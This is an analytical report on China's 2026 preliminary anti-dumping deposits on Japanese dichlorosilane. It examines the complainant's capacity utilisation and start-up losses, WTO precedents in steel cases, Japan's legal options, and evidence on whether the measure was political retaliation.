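A separate calculation uses the ministry's figures for total Chinese output, published in kilograms, and Tangshan Sunfar's share of it, published as a range. In the first half of 2025 the total was 73.8 tonnes and the share at least 60%, so the company made at least 44.3 tonnes. In 2024 the total was 140.2 tonnes and the share at most 85%, so it made at most 119.2 tonnes. Converting both limits with the output index gives a 2022 output of 10.0 to 11.6 tonnes. The right-hand column of the table divides the resulting output by a capacity of 500 tonnes a year.

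| | Utilisation from the ministry's index | Utilisation from output and 500 tonnes of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.4–2.4% | 2.0–2.3% |
| 2023 | 9–14% | 12–14% |
| 2024 | 15–25% | 21–24% |
| First half of 2025 | 13–22% | 18–21% |

The two methods give similar results: the plant used almost none of its capacity in 2022 and about a fifth of it in 2024. The group's own figure for the whole of 2025, 26.35%, continues the trend.

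In 2024 the plant produced between 103 and 119 tonnes, about twice its sales in China. Some of the rest went into stock. The ministry did not say how much the company exported or used itself.

### The start-up explanation

Some of a chemical plant's costs, such as depreciation, maintenance and most wages, hardly change with output. Suppose these fixed costs are 10 million yuan a year. They would come to 1,000 yuan per kilogram at an output of 10 tonnes, 91 yuan at 110 tonnes and 25 yuan at 400 tonnes. No realistic price for DCS would have covered 1,000 yuan per kilogram, so Tangshan Sunfar could expect heavy losses in 2022 even without competition from Japan.

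Its results fit this pattern. The company was already losing money in 2022, when Japanese gas was at its most expensive. By 2024 its total loss had grown by 26%, but it was selling almost six and a half times as much gas. The loss on each kilogram sold had therefore fallen by about four-fifths:

1.26 ÷ 6.47 ≈ 0.19

In the first half of 2025 the loss per kilogram was down to about 14% of the 2022 level.

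In 2025 Tangshan Sunfar used 28% of its capacity for electronic-grade trichlorosilane and under 5% for electronic-grade silicon tetrachloride, according to 三孚股份. Neither gas is part of the DCS case, which suggests that low utilisation is a general problem for the company. But foreign suppliers are strong in those markets too, so the comparison can't rule out pressure from imports. The group described DCS and these two gases as being in stable production and gradually entering the market.

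Tangshan Sunfar as a whole had revenue of 35.7 million yuan in 2025 and a net loss of 8.8 million. It makes DCS from trichlorosilane supplied by its parent, so its profits depend partly on the price its parent charges. The ministry rejected a price between related companies as unreliable when it calculated Denal Silane's margin, but it did not discuss whether the same problem affected the complainant's costs.

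### How much the fall in price cost

Tangshan Sunfar sold at most 60 tonnes in China in 2024, and its price was at most about 31 yuan per kilogram lower than in 2022 (13% of 240 yuan). The fall in price therefore cost it no more than roughly 1.9 million yuan that year.

The size of the Chinese producer's loss on DCS is confidential, but the ministry's figures for return on investment indicate its scale. The index of that return fell from −100 in 2022 to −115 in 2023, which the ministry said was a drop of 0.87 percentage points. An index value of −100 is therefore a loss of about 5.8% of the money invested. If the DCS business had 100 million yuan invested in it in 2022, it lost about 5.8 million yuan that year and 7.3 million in 2024.

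The investment of 100 million yuan is an assumption, but a plausible one, because Tangshan Sunfar had total assets of 286 million yuan at the end of 2025, spread over its three products. With that investment, the fall in price explains at most about a quarter of the 2024 loss. If the investment was only 50 million yuan, the price fall could explain about half.

The same estimate also partly supports the ministry's case. The company's loss grew by about 1.5 million yuan between 2022 and 2024, and a price effect of up to 1.9 million yuan could account for all of that increase. Lower prices may well have worsened the company's position, but most of the loss came from having so much unused capacity.

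### The ministry's best reply

Fixed costs do not fully explain the company's losses. Its total loss grew in both 2023 and 2024 even though sales rose and each additional kilogram should have contributed something towards those costs. Either fixed costs went up, or the company earned very little on the extra gas, for which falling prices are an obvious possible reason. The loss narrowed by 26% in the first half of 2025, when the Japanese price was nearly stable, but the company was also selling 21% more gas.

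The ministry could also object to using 2022 as the starting point. If Japanese companies were already dumping that year, Tangshan Sunfar's price was already too low, and measuring the fall since then understates the harm. According to the complaint, the average price in Japan was about 432 yuan per kilogram in 2024. If Japanese gas had cost that much in China, Tangshan Sunfar could have charged far more and still been cheaper.

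Assuming an investment of 100 million yuan, the company would have needed an extra 120 to 160 yuan per kilogram to break even in 2024. If it was charging about 209 yuan, the most that the ministry's figures allow, it would have needed a price of at least 330 yuan. In 2022 its gas sold for at least a quarter less than Japanese gas. The same discount from 432 yuan would have given it a price of no more than about 320 yuan. At best, it would have come close to covering its costs, even with most of the plant idle. That assumes chipmakers would have paid nearly twice as much rather than switch to another supplier, which seems optimistic.

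Dumping could also have kept Tangshan Sunfar's plant idle for longer, because cheap Japanese gas gives a chip factory less reason to do the work of testing a new supplier. The start-up losses would then be partly a result of the imports. This is probably the strongest argument available to the ministry, but the ministry did not develop it. It would have to show that factories delayed or abandoned tests because of the Japanese price, and the bargaining records it described concern the price of gas that customers were willing to buy. Huxiu made a similar point about the future, arguing that persistent losses would leave Chinese producers without the money for research, testing and expansion.

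### Other causes of the losses

The ministry devoted several pages to the imports and one sentence to other possible causes of the injury: imports that were not dumped, restrictive trade practices and competition between foreign and Chinese producers, changes in consumption and substitute products, technology, exports, the condition of the Chinese product and force majeure. It found no evidence that any of these had contributed, and gave no figures or reasons.

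The list includes neither start-up costs nor excess capacity. The ministry noted that utilisation was extremely low from the start and remained far below the planned rate, which it did not publish. But it treated this as a sign of the injury, and never asked whether a 500-tonne plant in a 333-tonne market could have made money at any price its Japanese competitors might have charged.

Some of the factors the ministry listed deserved more attention. In 2022 Japanese imports and total Chinese output together came to 284 tonnes, 49 tonnes short of demand. The remaining gas, about 15% of the market, must have come from other countries or from older stocks. In the first half of 2024 the shortfall was 43 tonnes. If the remaining gas was imported, its price would matter to an argument about who sets prices in China, but the ministry did not report that price.

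Information about competition among Chinese producers is also limited. Tangshan Sunfar's rivals in China made between 7 and 9 tonnes in 2022 and between 21 and 38 tonnes in 2024. None of them answered the ministry's questionnaire, so their prices and profits are unknown.

That competition is about to become much stronger. According to 东方财富网, Jinhong Gas was running trial production in January 2026 at a plant designed for 200 tonnes a year, and Heyuan Gas hoped to begin selling DCS in the first half of the year. Tangshan Sunfar plans to expand its annual capacity from 500 to 850 tonnes. Together, Sunfar and Jinhong would then be able to make 1,050 tonnes a year, more than twice China's annual rate of use in early 2025. With that much capacity, prices could stay low even if Japanese suppliers left the market.

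## Past WTO rulings: how similar Chinese findings have fared

China and Japan are both parties to the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement. China has lost three WTO cases over steel in which its Commerce Ministry used similar reasoning to that in the DCS case. These precedents give Japan a good argument against the ministry's explanation of Tangshan Sunfar's losses, and a less certain one about price depression. But they also suggest that quick relief is unlikely, since each case took more than two years, and in at least two China kept its duties for all or nearly all of the normal five years.

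### The WTO rules

Article 3.1 of the Agreement requires an authority to base any finding of injury on "positive evidence" and to examine that evidence objectively.

Article 3.2, like Chinese law, requires the authority to consider import volumes and price effects. Significant price undercutting, price depression or prevention of price rises can each be enough to show a price effect, so an authority may find price depression without finding undercutting.

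Article 3.5 also resembles the Chinese rule on causation. The authority must examine other known factors hurting the domestic industry at the same time, and may not blame the imports for harm those factors cause.

Article 6.8 allows substitute evidence in much the same circumstances as Article 21 of the Chinese Regulations, and Annex II sets conditions for using it. The authority has to tell companies what information it needs and warn them what will happen if they don't provide it. If it rejects a company's evidence, it should promptly say why and give the company a chance to explain. If it relies on the complaint, it should use "special circumspection" and, where practicable, check the figures against independent sources and other companies' answers. A company that withholds information may still get a worse result than one that cooperates.

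Under Article 7, the authority can impose provisional measures only after it has given companies an adequate opportunity to comment, reached preliminary findings of dumping and injury, and judged that the measures are necessary to prevent injury during the investigation. It must also wait 60 days after opening the case. The measures can normally last up to four months, or six if the exporters ask for it, according to the 2026 report on unfair trade by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). These limits rise to six and nine months if the authority is considering a duty below the full dumping margin.

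### Three cases that China lost

| WTO case | Product | Complaint filed, final report adopted | What China did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS414 | American electrical steel | September 2010, November 2012 | Issued new findings, kept the duties and lost again in 2015 |
| DS454 | Japanese stainless steel tubes | December 2012, October 2015 | Ended the duties |
| DS601 | Japanese stainless steel slabs, plates and coils | June 2021, July 2023 | Missed the agreed deadline and let the duties lapse after five years |

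The closest precedent on price depression is the electrical steel case, which concerned grain-oriented steel used in transformer cores. Chinese producers complained about American and Russian suppliers in July 2009, according to Prusa and Vermulst's *China – Countervailing and Anti-dumping Duties on Grain Oriented Flat-rolled Electrical Steel*. The United States challenged the resulting duties at the WTO on 15 September 2010, according to USTR's *Countervailing and Anti-Dumping Duties on Grain Oriented Flat-Rolled Electrical Steel*, and won on virtually every issue.

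The WTO's Appellate Body held that an authority must consider whether imports help to explain a fall in domestic prices, not just observe that prices fell while the imports were arriving. The ministry had relied on both the price and the volume of the imports, and had never said that volume alone would have been sufficient, so China could not defend its finding on volume alone.

The ministry then issued new findings and kept the duties. The American steel appears to have cost more than the Chinese steel, and the ministry again relied on price depression and price suppression (preventing price rises), without finding undercutting. A second WTO panel rejected this reasoning but did not specify what evidence would have been enough. The duties were at or near the end of their normal five years when the WTO adopted that report on 31 August 2015. China still imposed an anti-dumping duty on the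 same product, electrical steel, from Japan in July 2016, and METI listed it as still in force in June 2025.

The tubes case was about high-performance seamless stainless steel tubes. Japan complained on 20 December 2012, and the European Union brought a parallel case six months later. According to antidumping.vn's *Dispute Settlement DS454* (2013), which reproduces WTO case data, Japan's claims covered price effects, causation, substitute evidence and the length of provisional measures. The panel's 2015 report was mixed, and all the parties appealed. The Appellate Body upheld the findings against China and reversed most of those in its favour. The defects in China's findings included unfair price comparisons in the dumping calculation and problems in the injury analysis. The tubes are not among the 18 Japanese products on METI's list of Chinese duties in force in June 2025.

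### The stainless steel ruling of 2023

In July 2019, China imposed duties on stainless steel slabs, plates and coils from Japan, South Korea, Indonesia and the European Union. Japanese companies faced rates of 18.1% to 29.0%, according to METI's 2023 case summary, *China – Anti-Dumping Measures on Stainless Steel Products from Japan*.

The ministry had compared average import prices with average Chinese prices, although both averages mixed slabs, plates and coils. An average can fall because customers buy more of the cheapest product, even if no individual price changes. The WTO panel report *China – Anti-Dumping Measures on Stainless Steel Products from Japan* (2023) found that the ministry had not shown the prices to be comparable. It therefore rejected the finding of price depression and the parts of the injury and causation analysis that depended on it.

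China argued that Japan couldn't challenge price findings based on the best information available unless it also challenged the use of that information. The panel disagreed, saying that an authority that uses such information must still examine it objectively and explain its conclusions.

Japan also argued that its steel could not have depressed the price of the Chinese steel because it was consistently more expensive. The panel had already rejected the price finding on other grounds and did not rule on this argument. It therefore left open whether more expensive imports can depress domestic prices, which is the question that matters most for DCS.

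China did not appeal, and the WTO adopted the report on 28 July 2023. The two governments agreed that China would comply by 8 May 2024. According to METI's *China's Measure Imposing Anti-Dumping Duties on Stainless Steel Products Originating from Japan Revoked* (2024), the duties continued past that date and lapsed on 22 July, exactly five years after they began. China opened a review of whether to extend the duties on the other suppliers but excluded Japan. The ruling therefore probably spared Japan an extension, but it did not shorten the original five-year term.

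### How the DCS ruling compares

No WTO panel has examined the DCS ruling. The table is an analysis based on the Agreement and the earlier cases.

| Issue | Article | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Finding price depression without undercutting | 3.2 | China |
| Proof that Japanese prices depressed the Chinese price | 3.2 | Unclear |
| Comparing Japanese gas with Chinese gas | 3.1, 3.2 | China, on the present evidence |
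| Treatment of other causes | 3.5 | Japan |
| Shin-Etsu's chance to explain its answer | 6.8, Annex II | Japan |
| Air Liquide Japan's chance to explain its answer | 6.8, Annex II | China |
| Checks on the complainant's prices | 6.8, Annex II | Japan, slightly |
| Start date and size of the deposits | 7 | China |

### Can imports that cost more depress a price?

Imports can in principle depress prices without undercutting them. Article 3.2 treats the two as alternatives, and the Japanese suppliers' large market share makes it plausible that their prices influenced everyone else's.

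The ministry's proof is less secure. Its best evidence is Tangshan Sunfar's negotiation records. If those records cover many customers over several years, they could provide the explanation that was missing in the electrical steel case. If they cover only a few negotiations, the ministry would have to rely more on the two prices falling together, which they did not do consistently. A panel would want to know why Tangshan Sunfar's price fell by about 13% in the second half of 2024, when the Japanese price hardly changed.

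Timing is another difficulty, because the ministry found dumping only for July 2024 to June 2025, and almost all of the fall in the Japanese price came earlier. A similar gap helped China in the stainless steel case, where the panel rejected one of Japan's arguments because nickel prices had fallen before the period for which the ministry had found dumping. Japan could use the same reasoning to ask how the ministry knows that the cheaper gas of 2023 was dumped. This would probably not decide the case by itself, since investigations normally look at injury over a longer period than dumping.

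China is in a better position on comparability than it was in the steel case. DCS is a single chemical, and the ministry compared what end customers paid for each supplier's gas. The gas exporters also sent no documents to support their claim of higher quality. The Japanese steelmakers had submitted evidence of differences between products, and the panel faulted the ministry for not examining it properly.

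Japan still has some room to argue. The ministry discussed customers' qualification tests when deciding whether the gases were similar enough to count as the same product, but its price analysis essentially just repeated the conclusion that they were. The steel panel did not accept a general finding of this kind as proof that prices were comparable. Container sizes could also matter, because a shift to cheaper large containers would lower the average price without any real price cut.

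### Is one sentence on other causes enough?

The ministry's sentence on other causes probably isn't enough if the exporters raise the obvious alternative explanation. It closely follows the non-exhaustive list of examples in Article 3.5 of the Anti-Dumping Agreement. The ministry says there is no evidence for any of them but gives no reasoning for a panel to review.

The ministry did more in the stainless steel case but still lost part of the argument. In discussing rising nickel prices, it claimed that imports had forced Chinese producers to sell below cost, but it did not identify the evidence or say how large the losses were, and the panel rejected that analysis. The ministry also considered the cost of stricter environmental rules and noted that the five Chinese producers' total expenses had not increased significantly. Japan failed to show that this explanation, a reasoned paragraph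 with a few figures, was inadequate.

The ministry has written no such paragraph about Tangshan Sunfar's start-up costs or excess capacity. China's best defence is that Article 3.5 covers only *known* causes. In 2000, a WTO panel ruling on Thai duties on Polish steel beams held that an authority need not search for causes nobody has raised. The DCS ruling mentions no company that blamed the losses on the size of the plant.

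However, the ministry itself found that the plant ran far below its planned rate throughout, which is Japan's strongest point on injury. The ministry would struggle to claim that it did not know about the idle capacity, though it could say that nobody had presented this as a separate cause of injury. The exporters could remove that defence by making the argument in writing before the final ruling.

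### Was Shin-Etsu given a chance to explain?

Annex II requires an authority to tell a company that it is rejecting the company's evidence, and to let the company respond. The published record does not show that the ministry did this for Shin-Etsu. The warnings that the ministry cites in the text Xinhua published were less specific, and all came before Shin-Etsu answered. The ruling records no follow-up questions to Shin-Etsu, although the ministry sent some to other companies.

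Unless the ministry contacted Shin-Etsu without recording it, this point favours Japan. But the practical benefit may be small, because a second chance for Shin-Etsu to document its exports would not have supplied the missing data on costs and home-market sales.

Air Liquide Japan has a weaker complaint. The ministry asked about the Chinese affiliate's missing answer and published its reasons for rejecting the explanation, which is broadly what Annex II requires. The company could still argue that it had too little time.

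The ministry's use of Tangshan Sunfar's prices is easier to criticise, because Annex II calls for checks against other sources where practicable and the ministry published no comparison with the exporters' and importers' answers.

Japan would have to include these points explicitly in a WTO complaint. It made no claim under Article 6.8 in the stainless steel case, so the panel could not consider whether the ministry should have used different data.

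### The deposits themselves

The timing and size of the deposits look lawful, since the ministry waited well beyond the 60-day minimum and set them no higher than the provisional dumping margins.

The detailed ruling is weaker on necessity. The ministry found dumping, injury and causation, but never explained why deposits were needed to prevent injury during the investigation. It could reply that a company still losing money obviously needed protection. Japan could answer that the losses were already shrinking in the first half of 2025.

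Extending the deposits could create a new problem, because Chinese law permits them for up to nine months in special circumstances, while the Agreement attaches conditions to any period longer than four. If the ministry continues the deposits past early January 2027 without a request from the exporters, it would need to show that it was considering a duty below the full margin.

### Options before the final ruling

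The period for comments on the preliminary ruling ended in September, but the companies can still ask for the hearing that the ministry put off in May. Article 6.2 of the Agreement requires an authority to let opposing parties meet on request, so refusing now would be riskier than postponing was. The companies will have a last chance to respond when the ministry discloses the essential facts.

METI advises companies to submit all important evidence and arguments in writing during the investigation, because a WTO panel cannot base its decision on evidence first presented at the WTO. For DCS, that includes proof of quality differences, records from the Air Liquide affiliate and any analysis of Tangshan Sunfar's start-up losses. METI also warns companies not to contradict each other on injury, since the authority makes a single finding for all Japanese exports.

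Japan's government can also submit its own views, attend a hearing and raise the case in the WTO's anti-dumping committee, which meets twice a year. None of these steps obliges China to change its decision.

Under Article 53 of China's Anti-Dumping Regulations, a company can seek administrative review of a final determination or a decision to impose duties, or challenge it in the Chinese courts. The article does not mention preliminary rulings, so it offers no clear way to remove the deposits now.

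### A possible WTO case

METI has long criticised how such investigations work. In its 2026 report, it groups China with India, South Korea and Brazil, and complains of opaque procedures, poorly explained decisions and too little opportunity for companies to comment. The DCS ruling fits parts of that description, particularly in its treatment of other causes. But METI represents an exporting country's interests, and Japan itself has charged a 95.2% anti-dumping duty on Chinese graphite electrodes since 2025, so a rate near 100% is not by itself a sign of abuse.

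Japan could request WTO consultations, and then a panel if those failed. Under Article 17.4 of the Agreement, a government can challenge deposits on their own only if they have a significant impact and it believes the authority broke the conditions in Article 7.1, which include the necessity test. Waiting for a final duty and then challenging the whole investigation would be simpler. Japan's tubes complaint covered both the preliminary and the final determinations, according to the WTO.

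If China imposes a final duty in January 2027 and Japan complains immediately, the pace of the three steel cases suggests that the WTO would adopt a final report between February and November 2029. China might then get more time to comply, as it did in the stainless steel case, where the agreed period was about nine months. WTO rulings don't normally lead to refunds of duties already paid.

The small amount of trade is another reason for Japan to hesitate. Chinese buyers spent roughly 65 million yuan (about ¥1.4 billion) on Japanese DCS in 2024. By comparison, Japan exported about ¥9.2 billion of the disputed stainless steel products to China in 2019, according to METI's *WTO Panel Decides China's Measure Imposing Anti-Dumping Duties on Stainless Steel Products* (2023). METI says it considers the interests of the whole industry as well as the affected companies when deciding whether to bring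 a case.

China would find it hard to block a ruling by appealing. The WTO's Appellate Body no longer functions, so a losing government can normally stall a case by appealing to it. But Japan and China both belong to the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), whose members agree to send appeals to arbitrators instead. Japan joined in March 2023, and METI counted both countries among the 54 participants in July 2024. In July 2025, MPIA arbitrators ruled against China in a case brought by the European Union, finding a Chinese policy inconsistent with WTO intellectual property rules, JD Supra reported.

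By METI's count, Japan had brought eight anti-dumping complaints at the WTO by the end of March 2026, two of them against China. There is no known Japanese complaint over DCS. Waiting for the final ruling would give Japan a more definite decision to challenge, but it would also give the Commerce Ministry time to question Shin-Etsu and write a proper analysis of other causes.

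## Statements and timing: Japan's protest and the question of political pressure

The Japanese government's protest on 8 September was most likely about China's export controls on dual-use goods, although much of the English-language coverage said it was about the DCS deposits. Japanese officials have repeatedly criticised the export controls for targeting Japan, but they have been much more careful in what they say about the dumping case.

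### What Kihara said

Minoru Kihara, Japan's chief cabinet secretary and top government spokesperson, discussed the deposits and the export controls at a press conference on 8 September. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that he had protested against China's curb on DCS, but it quoted only two words from him, "respond appropriately".

Jiji Press' *Japan Urges China to Withdraw Antidumping Measures* went further, quoting Kihara as saying of the deposits, "We have strongly protested the measures and requested their withdrawal." The Japanese news agency's revised story, *Japan to Assess Impact from China’s Antidumping Measures* (2026), dropped that sentence and kept only his promise to examine the impact and respond. It also added comments from the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, who said Japan had been urging China to withdraw the *export controls*.

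A Japanese-language report, Reuters' *中国の反ダンピング措置、日本企業の活動に不当な影響ないよう対応* (2026), probably explains the confusion. It quotes Kihara on each subject separately:

| Subject | Kihara's position, according to Reuters |
|---|---|
| DCS deposits | The government will work closely with the affected companies, examine the investigation and its impact, and act to prevent undue harm to their business |
| Dual-use export controls | Japan strongly protests and has asked China to withdraw them |

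Jiji's first story seems to have presented his comments about the export controls as comments about the deposits. The Associated Press may have made the same mistake.

An official transcript would settle the question, but the government's English pages for these briefings, such as the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara* (2026) for 3 September, have video but no transcript. Reuters' reporting is the best evidence available, and Jiji's revision is consistent with it. Japanese diplomats may still have complained about the deposits in private, but there is no report that they did.

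Akazawa's comments earlier in the summer show how differently the Japanese government talks about the export controls. In METI's 30 June *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026), he called the controls announced in January and February "completely unacceptable" and said Japan had strongly protested and demanded that China rescind them. He made the same protest about new restrictions announced on 29 June.

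Tokyo has good reason to be more restrained about dumping. WTO rules allow anti-dumping measures, and Japan was charging its own provisional anti-dumping duty on Chinese goods on the day Kihara spoke. The Japanese cabinet had approved that duty on 3 July for certain cold-rolled stainless steel from China and Taiwan, and it was to run from 9 July to 8 November (METI, 2026). Japan could still object to how China had handled the DCS case, but it could hardly object to provisional measures as such.

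Akazawa said on 8 September that he wanted to work more closely with like-minded countries, including the other G7 members, on Chinese trade practices. In the remarks Jiji and Reuters quoted, neither he nor Kihara called the deposits retaliation.

### Beijing's account

The Commerce Ministry describes the DCS case as an ordinary trade dispute. Its spokesperson said on 7 September that the ministry had acted on a request from domestic industry and followed Chinese law and WTO rules, Xinhua reported. In the English version published by the state-run newspaper Global Times, *China finds dumping of Japan-origin dichlorosilane imports in preliminary probe* (2026), the spokesperson added that China uses such measures with "prudence and restraint". The ministry had also attributed the investigation to a domestic application when it opened the case in January. Seo noted that the September announcement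 mentioned no political background.

The ministry has been much more open about the politics of its export controls. On 29 June it placed 20 Japanese entities, including the National Institute for Defense Studies, on its export control list. Exporters may not send them dual-use goods, and people and organisations outside China may not pass on to them dual-use goods that originated in China. The ministry's spokesperson said the aim was to curb Japan's "reckless moves toward neo-militarism", according to Xinhua's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026).

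The ministry put another 20 entities, including Mitsui E&S and Terra Drone, on a watch list the same day, saying it could not verify who would use the goods or for what. Exporters can still apply to supply these entities, but only under individual licences. They must submit a risk assessment and promise in writing that the goods will not strengthen Japan's military, according to Global Times' *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list* (2026).

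The difference in tone gives Beijing's account of the DCS case a little support, because the ministry clearly acknowledges political reasons for some of its measures against Japan. But a government can openly justify export controls on security grounds. Anti-dumping law offers no such justification, and admitting to retaliation would give Japan an argument at the WTO. We would therefore expect the ministry to describe the case in purely commercial terms whatever its motive.

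### The dispute since November 2025

China and Japan were arguing about trade before the current dispute. When Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi met President Xi Jinping on 31 October 2025, she expressed serious concern about Chinese export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in electric vehicles and weapons. The two leaders agreed that the relevant authorities should communicate more, according to the *Japan-China Summit Meeting (Summary)* from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan.

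In November, Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could create a situation threatening Japan's survival. This is a legal term for circumstances in which Japan may use force to help another country without having been attacked itself. China demanded that she retract the remark. Tokyo replied that its position on Taiwan, based on a 1972 joint communiqué with China, had not changed, according to *日本在日中關係冰冷之際加強與盟友協調* (2026), a commentary from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

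| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Takaichi makes her remarks on Taiwan |
| 8 December 2025 | Tangshan Sunfar files its dumping complaint |
| 6 January 2026 | China announces controls on dual-use exports to Japan |
| 7 January 2026 | China opens the DCS investigation |
| February 2026 | China announces restrictions on named Japanese entities |
| 29 June 2026 | China bans dual-use exports to 20 more entities and puts another 20 on its watch list |
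| 9 July 2026 | Japan's provisional duty on Chinese and Taiwanese stainless steel begins |
| 7 September 2026 | China issues its preliminary ruling on DCS |
| 18 November 2026 | Takaichi and Xi shake hands at a summit in Shenzhen |

China also urged its citizens not to travel to Japan and restricted shipments of some rare earths, according to Business Today's *Japan Confirms No Formal Talks With China Despite Brief APEC Encounter* (2026). Akazawa said in June that Japanese companies had suffered from slow export permits and long customs inspections. These measures affect far more of Japan's economy than the DCS deposits do.

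The two governments have had little high-level contact since. Akazawa went to China in May for a trade meeting of APEC, a group of Pacific economies, and was the most senior Japanese official to visit since the dispute began. He met Chinese officials briefly but held no formal talks. At the APEC meeting, he criticised arbitrary export controls on rare earths without naming a country.

Takaichi first visited China as prime minister for the APEC leaders' summit in November. Japanese officials tried beforehand to make sure Xi would not snub her, according to The Star's *Japan works to shield Takaichi from any Xi snub* (2026). The Straits Times' *Takaichi to attend APEC in first China trip as Japan PM* (2026) reported that a meeting between Takaichi and Xi was thought unlikely.

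Takaichi and Xi shook hands before the group photograph. Takaichi said a few words and Xi smiled without replying, according to Sputnik's *習近平與高市早苗握手* (2026), which cited the South China Morning Post. Japan's foreign ministry called the handshake normal diplomatic courtesy.

On the same trip, Takaichi met the leaders of the United States, Australia and India in Manila. Sputnik reported that their final document criticised economic pressure and arbitrary export restrictions without naming China. So Japan was still pressing its case on export controls in late November, but neither government is known to have taken a new public step on DCS since the week of the ruling.

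### Who sees political pressure, and how sure they are

Many news organisations have linked the deposits to Takaichi's remarks, some more cautiously than others.

Jiji Press's *China Imposes Antidumping Measure on Chip Material from Japan* said the move was "believed to be part of a Beijing pressure campaign", without saying who believed it. According to Seo, the newspaper Asahi said the measure could be part of China's economic pressure, while Nikkei attributed the idea to some observers. The Associated Press said more definitely that China had opened the investigation "as part of various measures against Japan", but named no source. Stan described the deposits as a way to squeeze chip supply through anti-dumping law instead of export controls.

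*中方一出手，日媒就敏感* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, collected several of these accounts to dismiss them. It quoted Bloomberg as saying that China was further increasing its pressure on Japan. It also quoted a January article in the Japanese technology outlet TECH+, which used the Chinese saying about killing a chicken to scare the monkey, meaning to punish one target as a warning to others. Guancha replied that the Commerce Ministry had already given a clear reason for the case, the domestic complaint.

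None of these reports cites a Chinese official or document that connects the DCS case to Taiwan. The argument depends almost entirely on timing.

### How suspicious is the timing?

The most suspicious date is 7 January, when the ministry opened the case one day after announcing the export controls, though it had until 6 February to decide on Tangshan Sunfar's complaint. Even a Chinese state newspaper's short article on the DCS investigation, *China initiates anti-dumping probe into Japanese chemical import* (Wang, 2026), mentioned the export controls.

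A rough calculation gives an idea of how unusual this is. There were about 42 working days between the complaint and the deadline. If the ministry had picked one at random, the chance of landing on 6 January or the working day either side of it would have been:

3 ÷ 42 ≈ 7%

That is low enough to be suspicious, but I wouldn't give it much weight, because ministries don't choose dates at random and announcements may bunch after the New Year holiday. People would also have noticed if the case had opened alongside some other measure, such as the February lists, so the chance of some striking coincidence was higher than 7%.

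The calculation also applies only to the opening date. The ministry might have chosen that day for effect even if it would have accepted the complaint anyway.

The date of the complaint is harder to interpret. Tangshan Sunfar filed it no more than about five weeks after Takaichi's remarks. The Japanese price had fallen most steeply in 2023, so the company could arguably have complained much earlier. But it had barely started selling the gas in 2022, and a longer record of losses made its complaint stronger. By December 2025 it could show three and a half years.

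The complaint named only Japan. According to Chinese customs data that Guancha took from Bloomberg, South Korea overtook Japan as China's largest foreign source of DCS in 2025. If so, leaving South Korea out would look odd.

The Commerce Ministry's figures make this unlikely, at least for the first half of 2025. Japanese suppliers then had 59.5% of the Chinese market and Tangshan Sunfar had at least 13%. All other suppliers, Chinese and foreign, therefore had at most 27.5% combined, less than half the Japanese share. South Korea would have needed a very strong second half to finish the year ahead of Japan.

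The customs data probably include the other products that share DCS's customs code. They show Chinese imports from Japan of about $2.6 million in July 2026 alone, while the ministry's figures for 2024 imply an average of about $750,000 a month. Importers might have stocked up before the ruling, but they would have had to more than triple the 2024 monthly average to explain the difference. Japan was the obvious target for a Chinese producer with a commercial complaint, so the choice of country is weak evidence about motive.

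### Evidence from before the dispute

Much of the evidence in the case is older than Takaichi's remarks. Japanese prices had already fallen by 2024, and the period the ministry examined for dumping ended more than four months before she spoke. The price fall was therefore not invented in response to the Taiwan dispute, whether or not the ministry's reasoning is sound.

Companies usually spend months preparing a dumping complaint, so Tangshan Sunfar probably began work on its complaint before November. It needed prices in Japan, import volumes and prices in China, and several years of its own results.

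It's hard to be certain, though. The data ended in June 2025, but a company that started work in November and reported by half-year would have used the same cut-off. Tangshan Sunfar also bought some of its evidence ready-made, including the market survey behind its Japanese price. A month would have been very little time to prepare a complaint of this kind, but perhaps not impossible for one company dealing with a single chemical.

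The pace of the case after January doesn't suggest much urgency either. The ministry imposed deposits about six months later than it could have, while it was announcing restrictions on dozens of Japanese entities by much quicker means.

DCS would also be an ineffective way to hurt Japan's economy. Guancha reported that a Shin-Etsu spokesperson told Agence France-Presse the gas was a "very small part" of its business and that the company expected no major impact. Investors seem to have been more worried at first, as Shin-Etsu's shares fell by almost 4% at one point on 8 January, the day after the investigation opened. A measure that does little economic damage can still be useful as a warning, which was the point of the TECH+ comparison. But China was already putting much heavier pressure on Japan through rare earths.

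### Earlier Chinese cases against Japanese goods

China has brought dumping cases against Japanese materials in other years, including when relations were better. Three useful comparisons are the cases on preforms, the glass rods that manufacturers draw into optical fibre, and on two plastics used for machine and car parts, polyphenylene sulphide and polyacetal.

| Product | Economies targeted | Case opened | Final duties began | Rates for Japanese companies |
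|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical fibre preforms | Japan, United States | March 2014 | August 2015 | 8.0–9.1% |
| Polyphenylene sulphide | Japan, United States, South Korea, Malaysia | May 2019 | December 2020 | 25.2–69.1% |
| Polyacetal (copolymer) | Japan, United States, European Union, Taiwan | May 2024 | May 2025 | 24.5–35.5% |
| DCS | Japan | January 2026 | No final duty yet | 80.8–99.2% (provisional) |

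The polyphenylene sulphide case is the best evidence that China acts against Japanese chemicals without a political quarrel. In 2019 relations were improving, and the two governments were preparing for a state visit to Japan by Xi. The other two cases are weaker evidence. In early 2014 relations were poor because of a dispute over islands in the East China Sea. China opened the polyacetal case days after the United States announced steep tariff increases on Chinese electric cars and other goods, so many people saw that case as retaliation too, though mainly against Washington and Brussels.

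All three earlier cases also targeted several economies at once. The DCS case targets only Japan, though Japan's large share of the market could be a commercial reason for this.

If the ministry hurried the DCS investigation for political reasons, it still moved no faster than it had on polyacetal. It took 243 days to reach a preliminary ruling on DCS and 242 days on polyacetal, from 19 May 2024 to 16 January 2025. The two older cases each took more than a year to reach that stage.

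The DCS rates are higher than those for Japanese companies in the earlier cases. Even Denal Silane's 80.8% exceeds the highest of those earlier rates, 69.1%. But high rates are not new in Chinese cases. American producers of polyphenylene sulphide, for example, faced duties of more than 200%.

The missing documents and the ministry's use of the complainant's prices also explain the DCS rates more directly. The ministry treats companies this way in other disputes, so the high rates are weak evidence of political motive, although political motives might well make a ministry stricter about missing documents.

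### China's own chip materials

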